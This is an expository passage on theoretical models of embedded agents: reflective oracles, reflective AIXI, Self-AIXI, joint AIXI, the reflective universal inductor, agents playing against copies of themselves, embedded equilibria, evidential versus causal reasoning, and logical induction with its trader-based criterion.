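$$E \text{ returns 1 with probability } \frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

If action 0 has a utility of 0.8 and action 1 has a utility of 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. The agent never simulates other agents, so two agents cannot get stuck simulating each other.

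In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 asks the oracle whether player 2 is more likely than not to show heads, and copies the answer. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and shows the opposite. By the reasoning used for the liar machine, both must show heads with probability 1/2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, but here an opponent is part of the program that describes the world.

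The agent needs a model of what would happen if it output 0 or 1, whatever its program actually outputs. The construction takes that model as given, so it does not solve the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills.

Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used the oracle in 2015 to build reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can produce. In other respects it works like AIXI. Two facts make the class closed under this kind of reasoning:

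- **The agent's forecast is in the class.** The weighted average of all the hypotheses is itself something that a program with the oracle can produce, once the oracle has filled any gaps in its probabilities.
- **The best policy needs nothing more powerful than the oracle.** A program can estimate the value of each action to any precision, and a query like the one above picks the better action and deals with ties.

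The 2015 paper stated the second fact without proof, and Leike and colleagues proved it. A world that contains several reflective AIXIs is therefore also a program with access to the oracle, so each of them has a hypothesis that describes that world, which is the grain of truth that AIXI lacks.

Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not computable used an environment that runs a copy of the agent and rewards the agent only for acting differently from the copy. A reflective world can contain such a copy without producing the same contradiction. No source discusses this case, but the reason follows from the independence of oracle calls. If the agent acts at random, the copy may act differently, so the environment can no longer guarantee a reward of 0 for following the policy.

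### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate it.

Their program lists all possible queries and searches for a table of answers. At stage $k$ it considers tables that cover the first $k$ queries, with every probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects a table if these short runs reveal a broken rule. It then extends a surviving table to the next query, and backtracks if no extension survives. Some table always survives, because the fixed-point proof guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounded versions of it always pass the test. Each stage has only a finite number of tables, so the search eventually settles on one for each stage, but nobody can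 tell when the answer to a given query has stopped changing.

Reflective oracles can be approximated despite being so informative. Their random answers remove enough information that programs cannot in general use them to decide which programs halt. If programs could do this, a program could calculate in advance how a limit-computable oracle would answer a question about that program, and then do the opposite with certainty.

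Reflective AIXI needs only ordinary computation and the oracle, so its actions are limit computable too. Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal.

### What the grain of truth does and does not guarantee

Kalai and Lehrer originally asked about infinitely repeated games in which every player knows the rules and sees every move. Wyeth and colleagues observe that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution for these games, and they provide one. Each player starts with a prior over all strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out, and plays the best reply to its beliefs. Play then comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time without being told to randomize.

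Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and in matching pennies they cannot both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it excludes arbitrary perturbations. They add that the way the oracle fills gaps in probabilities affects the exact value of each action, and can make the values equal. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the result depends on the oracle, since the players can randomize consistently only because the oracle they share makes their actions equal in value.

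If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example with two reflective Bayesian agents playing matching pennies. Agent 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 2 wins a third of the rounds and could win every round by learning the pattern and showing the opposite. Its hypotheses include the truth from the start, but its prior gives a high probability to a world in which any change of behaviour brings a reward of 0 forever. Agent 2 therefore expects to do better by winning a third of the rounds than by taking that risk, so it never experiments, and the agents never reach an equilibrium.

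An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Such agents explore enough to converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they begin without knowing that other players exist. The drawback is that each agent sometimes acts against its own best estimate.

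### Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions

Reflective AIXI can model agents as powerful as itself, but like AIXI it plans its own future actions instead of predicting them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that does predict them. It was inspired by game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which search through possible moves and train a network to reproduce the results of the search, but Self-AIXI does no search.

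It has two mixtures. One is the familiar mixture $\xi$ over environments. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which expresses the agent's uncertainty about how it will behave:

$$\zeta(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \omega_\pi \, \pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of policies it considers, $\omega_\pi$ is the starting weight of policy $\pi$, and $e_{<t}$ is the sequence of percepts before cycle $t$. Each action the agent takes is evidence about which policy it has. After a history $h$, it chooses

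$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a \; Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI's rule, this one has a single maximum, for the present action. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing what strategy we will end up following.

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and then also gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The idea is that if the self-model becomes accurate, $Q$ becomes the true value of each action given how the agent will really behave. Choosing the action with the highest $Q$ then improves on that behaviour whenever changing a single action can. A policy is optimal if changing a single action cannot improve it after any history.

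This argument depends on the self-model becoming accurate, which requires the agent's real policy to be in $\mathcal{P}$. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a class for which it holds. The requirement is circular because the policy depends on $\zeta$, which averages over a class that must already contain the policy. This is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent's model of itself instead of its model of an opponent.

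Wyeth and colleagues closed this gap with a reflective oracle. They let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every policy that a program with the oracle can carry out. This class contains a mixture $\zeta$ of its own members. A program with the oracle can estimate $Q$ to any precision and compare the actions, so Self-AIXI's policy is also in the class. The construction also works in worlds that contain other such agents, if the environments use the same oracle.

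### Histories the agent never reaches

The argument for convergence also includes the words "after any history", but Bayesian learning only makes the self-model accurate along the path the agent takes. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors in each round. The first gives a reward of 0.6. The second leads to two buttons, one giving a reward of 1 and the other giving nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI opens the second door and collects 1. If Self-AIXI's self-model initially gives it only an even chance of pressing the right button, it values the second door at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. It would press the right button if it ever reached the buttons, but it never goes there, so it never learns this.

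The original theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", a condition on what happens after histories that the agent's behaviour does not produce. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural. They note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments, and they leave that question open.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids it by changing the agent. Its version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$ in each cycle and otherwise follows the usual rule. In the example, the agent sometimes opens the other door by chance and presses the right button, which improves its self-model. Once it predicts that it will press the right button more than 60 percent of the time, it opens that door by choice. Kim and Lee prove that the agent eventually comes within a small margin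 of the best possible value, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy. The margin depends on $\tau$, because the random actions never stop. Exact convergence to AIXI still requires the old assumption.

Kim and Lee also describe an agent that predicts its own future reward directly from the history and each possible action, without a model of the environment. This agent also becomes nearly optimal. Its future reward depends on how it will act, so its predictions must account for the effects of its own policy. They again use a reflective oracle to make this possible.

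### The case for these agents and their limits

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness", mainly because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. One can therefore approximate reflective AIXI with a procedure that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped and gets closer to the ideal the longer it runs. AIXI is limit-computable only if it may choose slightly suboptimal actions. Reflective AIXI is also no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so the guarantees for Bayesian learning apply even when the world contains equally powerful agents.

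Fallenstein and colleagues see reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power as its serious limitation. It is unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement, since faster code has no value to an agent that already computes everything instantly. They still consider the idealization useful because it could help separate the problems caused by limited computing from those caused by being part of the world. This is a reasonable defence of the oracle as a research tool, but it does not address Demski and Garrabrant's view that being smaller than the world is itself one of the problems of embeddedness.

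The multi-agent theory also assumes that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for a single Self-AIXI agent, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. The results hold even if the true environment does not use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.

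Self-AIXI has a further limitation, which is that it keeps its model of itself apart from its model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter point out that its prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent. After any history, the weight of a policy $\pi$ together with an environment $\nu$ is then proportional to

$$\big[\omega_\pi \, \pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})\big] \times \big[w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})\big]$$

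The left bracket measures how well $\pi$ explains the agent's actions, and the right bracket measures how well $\nu$ explains its percepts. Self-AIXI therefore learns nothing about its world from learning what kind of agent it is. Even if the world contains an exact copy of Self-AIXI, it has to learn about the copy from scratch. Meulemans and colleagues classify Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent, which predicts its own actions but does not count itself as part of the world. Joint AIXI and their reflective universal inductor instead use a single model for actions and percepts.

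## Agents that predict their own actions and the world with one model

An agent that uses a single model to predict both its actions and its observations can learn about its surroundings from its own behaviour, which Self-AIXI cannot do. Its hypotheses are universes instead of environments. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, joint AIXI, and found that it can fail to learn a very simple world. Meulemans and colleagues start from the same idea but give the agent hypotheses that include its own reasoning, and some of these agents cooperate with copies of themselves.

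### An action as evidence about the world

After a history $h$, a universe $\lambda$ gives a probability $\lambda(a \mid h)$ to the agent's next action and a probability $\lambda(e \mid ha)$ to the percept that follows. The agent starts with a weight $w(\lambda)$ for each universe and updates the weights twice in each cycle, once for its action and once for the percept:

$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid hae) = w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid ha)}{\rho(e \mid ha)}$$

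Here $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. AIXI makes only the second kind of update.

For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes, one rich and one poor. In the rich universe, it goes left with probability 0.9 and always gets a reward of 1. In the poor universe, it goes left with probability 0.1 and always gets a reward of 0. If the agent goes left, the weight of the rich universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent expects a reward of 0.9. If it goes right, it expects 0.1. The direction doesn't affect the reward in either universe, but it is evidence about which universe the agent is in. An agent that updated only on percepts would expect 0.5 either way.

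To choose an action, the agent needs to know what would follow from each option. AIXI's environments are functions that answer this directly, whereas a universe simply produces histories. Meulemans and colleagues recover a function by conditioning on the action. They treat $\rho(e \mid ha)$ as if it were an environment and look for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward under

$$\rho^\pi(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\, \rho(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$$

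where $h_{k-1}$ is the history before cycle $k$. They call the result an embedded best response. In the example, the best response is to go left. If every universe is deterministic, considering an action rules out all universes in which the agent does something else. Meulemans and colleagues therefore describe these agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

Conditioning on an action works only if every action has a positive probability after every history. Including one universe in which everything happens at random guarantees this. It also removes the division by zero in the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, because an agent that is almost certain it will take the ten can still condition on taking the five. But the resulting prediction may be poor, since it comes entirely from the unlikely universes in which the agent takes the five.

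### Joint AIXI and the world that copies

Wyeth and Hutter began their work because they could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Joint AIXI changes as little of AIXI as possible. It takes Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$, which predicts any sequence of symbols, and applies it to the sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Its forecast of the next percept is

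$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_{t-1} a_t) = \xi_U(e_t \mid h_{t-1} a_t)$$

and its policy is the best one for that forecast. The hypotheses include every pairing of a lower semicomputable policy with a lower semicomputable environment, as well as universes in which the two depend on each other.

Joint AIXI has the same grain of truth problem as AIXI. Its mixture is lower semicomputable but the agent's policy is not, so the actions in its history come from a process outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee for such actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

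Their test world is about as simple as a world can be. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some infinite sequence of actions,

$$\xi^U(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards tends to zero as the sequence grows. The predictor never permanently learns that the reward copies the action. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it.

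AIXI cannot fail in this way. The copying environment has a fixed positive weight in AIXI's prior and gives the correct rewards a probability of 1 whatever the agent does, so the probability AIXI assigns to those rewards always stays above a fixed positive number. In joint AIXI, a universe also has to predict the actions, so universes that copy correctly can lose weight by predicting an awkward sequence of actions badly.

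A small change called normalization solves the problem for deterministic environments. Because programs can get stuck, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol may not add up to 1. Normalization divides each probability by their total, so that they add up to 1. The predictor then learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

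Together, the two theorems imply that joint AIXI's mistake is to keep assigning too much probability to the interaction ending, although the paper does not combine them. Normalization leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong percepts unchanged. Since the normalized predictor learns to copy, the wrong percept's probability must already have become negligible compared with the right one's before normalization. The missing probability therefore belongs to the possibility that no percept arrives. For example, the original predictor might give 0.7 to the right reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.299 to the history ending there. Normalization raises the 0.7 to more than 0.998.

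The failure theorem also leaves open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such damaging actions itself. The damaging sequences are uncomputable, but this does not rule them out, because joint AIXI's policy is also uncomputable. On the other hand, the best behaviour in the copying world is to output 1 forever, which gives a computable history that the mixture learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter show that the usual guarantee is missing, not that the agent fails, and they conclude that they do not know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

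### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues restore the guarantee by enlarging the class of universes to include ones that contain such agents. If the true universe has positive weight, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies to the whole history, so the agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth.

One way to build such a class is to let universes use a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor, a universal mixture $\rho$ over programs that may all consult an oracle about $\rho$ itself. Given a bit $b$, a fraction $p$ and a history $h$ written in binary, the oracle returns whether $\rho(b \mid h)$ is greater than $p$. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if $\rho(b \mid h)$ equals $p$.

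The definition is circular, because the oracle's answers depend on $\rho$, and $\rho$ averages over programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle's answers. Meulemans and colleagues proved that every lower semicomputable universal prior has at least one consistent solution. They do not know whether there is only one.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any chosen program | The next bit of the history, as the mixture predicts it |
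| Probability that a program never answers | Divided between 0 and 1 in an arbitrary way | Left out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Use of the oracle | Unlimited | Limited for each bit of output |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A limited number of steps, with a small error |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original theory because programs that get stuck add nothing to its predictions. It also resembles a trained model that predicts a stream of actions and observations. But its shared prior is a strong assumption for agents that have never met.

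The limit on queries is there to make the existence proof work. Before writing each bit, a program must compute, without using the oracle, the maximum number of queries it will make. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so agents that use the inductor search $k$ steps ahead and accept a small error. Beyond those steps, they assume that they will act as $\rho$ predicts, much as Self-AIXI does with $k = 1$. As $k$ grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, the agents approach the best response to their own beliefs.

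Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for some universal machine and some computable environment, an agent with a fixed $k$ never converges to the best response, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The result also covers Self-AIXI, and it refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that all reasonable classes of hypotheses, apart from a few exotic ones, satisfy the assumption behind Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI.

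### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent believes that its twin will make the same move with probability $q$, whichever move that is. Its expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q + 0(1-q) = 3q$$
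$$\text{defect: } 1q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$$

Cooperating is better when $3q > 5 - 4q$, which means $q > 5/7$, or about 0.71. An agent certain of the match compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

An agent may also have to discover that its opponent is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated game in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other player following the same policy, and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. The agents are in fact identical and deterministic, so they always make the same move.

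Suppose, for example, that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that a policy drawn from the prior is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each early round. Two copies always make the same move, whereas two unrelated players match half the time. Each matching round therefore doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. The probability that the next move matches is the probability that the other player is a copy plus half of the remaining probability.

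| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy | Probability of a matching move | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | Cooperate |

Both agents defect three times and cooperate in the fourth round. After that, the evidence that each is facing a copy of itself keeps growing, so they go on cooperating.

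This does not happen with every prior. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let $m$ be the prior probability of a policy that defects forever against a defector. The agents eventually cooperate if

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

and defect forever otherwise. If $m$ is 0.25, for example, $\alpha$ must be greater than 0.2. When permanent defection is common, two players who both keep defecting may easily be unrelated, so their matching moves are weak evidence of a copy.

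### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting if the other's strategy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues drop the assumption that it would stay the same. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, which may link the other agents' moves to its own.
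- Those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

Mutual cooperation meets both conditions if each twin believes that the other's action will match its own. Both cooperate, as each expected, so neither sees anything that contradicts this belief. Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium of this kind.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents approach such an equilibrium in infinitely repeated games where each agent knows its own payoffs and sees every move. The agents must have the truth among their hypotheses and compute exact best responses. A similar result holds when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn the rewards, but the equilibrium must then allow for the related private information the agents have gathered.

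Agents can converge in this way and still do badly. If they have to learn the rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Like the player of matching pennies who never experiments, an agent may keep to a poor policy because it expects any deviation to be disastrous. Meulemans and colleagues note that this problem may be worse for embedded agents, because they can treat deviating itself as evidence that they live in a bad universe, even if the deviation causes no harm.

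A stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, requires all agents to judge deviations by the same rule, a probability distribution over the ways their policies might be related. For exact twins, the rule is that if one defects, so does the other, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If the rule is that the other policies stay fixed, the ordinary Nash equilibria are embedded equilibria. In repeated games with known payoffs, agents that start with the same mixture end up close to an embedded equilibrium. The concept does not determine which rule is correct. The rule has to come from nature or a designer, for example through shared genes or the same program running on both sides.

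### Why a simplicity prior links an agent to its surroundings

In the twin example, the agent initially assigned a 10 percent probability to its opponent being a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs gives such possibilities substantial weight without any special assumption. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because the identical agents' shared program only has to be written once.

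They measure the link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by comparing the weight of the universe that combines them with the product of their separate weights:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\nu^\pi)}{w(\nu)\,w(\pi)} \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\nu^\pi) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\nu^\pi$ is the universe in which $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, and $K$ is the length of the shortest description. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and its surroundings consist mainly of a copy of it. Describing the two separately takes about 2,000 bits. Describing them together might take 1,020, with 20 bits for the instruction to run the program twice. Then $S$ is about 980 bits, apart from the constant, and the combined universe has about $2^{980}$ times the weight it would have if the agent and its surroundings were independent under the prior.

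Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for every choice of universal machine, the universal prior contains such links and their strength has no upper limit. The theorem does not show that an agent's actual surroundings are strongly linked to it.

Linked beliefs can also improve prediction. A higher starting weight for the true universe lowers the bound on total prediction error, so the bound is lower by $S$ when the agent and its surroundings resemble each other. When $S$ is negative, the bound is higher. Averaged over the agent's own prior, the linked model never predicts worse than one that treats the two as independent. This average favours the linked model by design because it weights each universe by the linked prior.

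The argument from simplicity does not determine how twins will play. A preference for short descriptions raises $\alpha$, the probability of a copy. But "always defect" is one of the shortest possible policies, so the same preference also raises $m$, which makes cooperation harder. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, the threshold $m/(1+m)$ is always below one half, so an $\alpha$ above one half is enough for cooperation. If $\alpha$ is lower, the outcome depends on both $\alpha$ and $m$, which are affected by the choice of universal machine.

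### Evidential or causal reasoning

Embedded best responses follow evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. A causal version of the same agent would update its weights on percepts but not on the action it is considering. It would be indifferent between left and right in the example of the rich and poor universes, and it would defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

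Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version for two reasons. It allows forms of cooperation that the causal version does not. It also fits current AI models better, because they estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent an intervention from outside.

Neither reason shows that evidential reasoning is correct. The first is that the theory gets good results among similar agents, which will not persuade someone who thinks that each twin should defect whatever the other does. The second is about what existing models can compute. The paper later makes a deeper argument. Causal reasoning treats an action as an intervention on a system, which makes sense if the agent is outside the system. When the agent's deliberation is part of the universe, nothing intervenes from outside, and ignoring what an action reveals discards information.

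The main objection is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The agent's move has no causal effect on its twin's. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. The objection is stronger in the case of the two universes, because the agent goes left although its direction makes no difference to its reward in either universe. If going left slightly reduced its reward, the agent would still go left and gain nothing in return.

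Learning answers part of this objection. If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, it learns to predict its own behaviour, and then it learns almost nothing new from taking an action it already expects. But to choose that action, the agent must compare it with actions it does not expect to take. Those would still be surprising, and the convergence theorem does not limit what the agent may infer from them. Twins are right to infer that if one defects, the other will too, because both run the same program. In other cases, the agent may wrongly infer that taking an unusual action would mean it lives in a bad universe, and so never take the action that would correct this belief.

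The results on joint AIXI also suggest a technical disadvantage. Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture, which first turns each universe into an environment and then updates the weights only on percepts. For any sequence of actions, this mixture gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own mixture gives them. It therefore learns the copying world without normalization, whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI loses this guarantee because it also updates the weights on actions, but those same updates allow an embedded agent to recognize its twin.

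## Logical induction as an ideal for a reasoner with limited computing power

Reflective AIXI and the reflective universal inductor both depend on oracles that no computer can implement. Logical induction starts with a reasoner that can do only a finite amount of computation each day and must form beliefs about facts it has not had time to work out. An ordinary program can produce these beliefs, including beliefs about itself. However, the theory covers only belief, and researchers who tried to build agents on it found that an agent may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

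### Uncertainty that thinking can settle

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may still be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and they can resolve it by thinking alone, whereas resolving the first requires an observation.

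Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In logic, an implication is true whenever its second half is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Applying the requirement only after somebody has proved the implication would not determine what the probabilities should be before then.

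Agents that act on proofs have a similar gap. FairBot, for example, is a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that a version of FairBot with limited computing power either finds the proof within its budget or does not. The survey presents logical induction as one way to get intermediate degrees of belief.

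### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues treat every sentence $\phi$ of a formal language as a share that pays 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false. The share's price on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on that day. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices.

A slow deductive process proves theorems. By day $n$ it has produced a finite list $D_n$, which might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Some plausible worlds contain contradictions that the process has not yet exposed.

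A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It must write down its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps may grow like $n^2$ or $n^3$ but not like $2^n$. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Let $T_i$ be the trade on day $i$, including the cash that the trader pays or receives, and let $\mathbb{W}(T_i)$ be its value in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the prices if the set

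$$\Big\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion, and many different sequences do.

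For example, suppose a sentence costs 0.30 and its negation costs 0.50. A trader buys one share of each for 0.80. Exactly one of the shares pays 1.00 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.20. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat this every day, gaining 20 after 100 days and 200 after 1,000 without risking a loss. The prices must therefore move until they add to 1. The trader can do this without understanding the sentence, and its trades don't determine whether the sentence should cost 0.40 or 0.90.

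A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but settle neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$. A trader buys 10 shares of $\phi$ at 0.20 and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once the deductive process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the shares are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

The criterion weakens an older standard of rationality, which is that no bookmaker should be able to offer a set of bets that the reasoner is bound to lose. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can win for certain, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic meets this standard. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookmaker to strategies that take polynomial time to compute.

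### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote a program that meets the criterion by setting prices against all the traders at once. On day $n$, it takes the first $n$ traders from a list that eventually includes every polynomial-time trader. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible world. It then adds the orders together as if they came from one large firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list.

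The program then looks for prices at which the firm cannot make money. Take a single sentence at price $p$ and two traders. One orders $2(0.6 - p)$ shares and the other orders $0.3 - p$, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order

$$2(0.6 - p) + (0.3 - p) = 1.5 - 3p$$

shares, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. At this price, the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2.

With many sentences, the proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it gains nothing in any world. The program searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$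 on day $n$, so its total gain stays below 1. If any one trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so no trader can.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if the traders' orders are continuous, just as a reflective oracle can exist only because its answers can be random. But a program can compute each day's prices exactly in finite time, while it can only approximate the oracle.

### Learning patterns faster than proof

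Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. One can prove it for input $n$ by running the program, and each run takes far longer than the last. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are easy to write down, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

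The price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the run that would prove $\phi_n$ needs a million times as long. Otherwise, a trader could buy one of these sentences whenever it cost less than, say, 0.99, wait for the proof, collect the profit and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one. The same result holds for any sequence of provable sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out.

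Even if the reasoner has no idea whether a program will output 0, 1 or 2, the probabilities it assigns to the three outputs come to add up to 1. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the probability it assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 and stays near that value until the reasoner has time to calculate the digit.

These guarantees concern the long run. No computable rule can give, for every theorem and every level below 1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a rule would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. The program would look for either a proof or a day when the price is at or below some level after the rule says it should stay above it. It would eventually find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable sentence never converges to 1.

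A logical inductor can also have bad prices on any finite number of days. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and left the other days alone, it would still satisfy the criterion.

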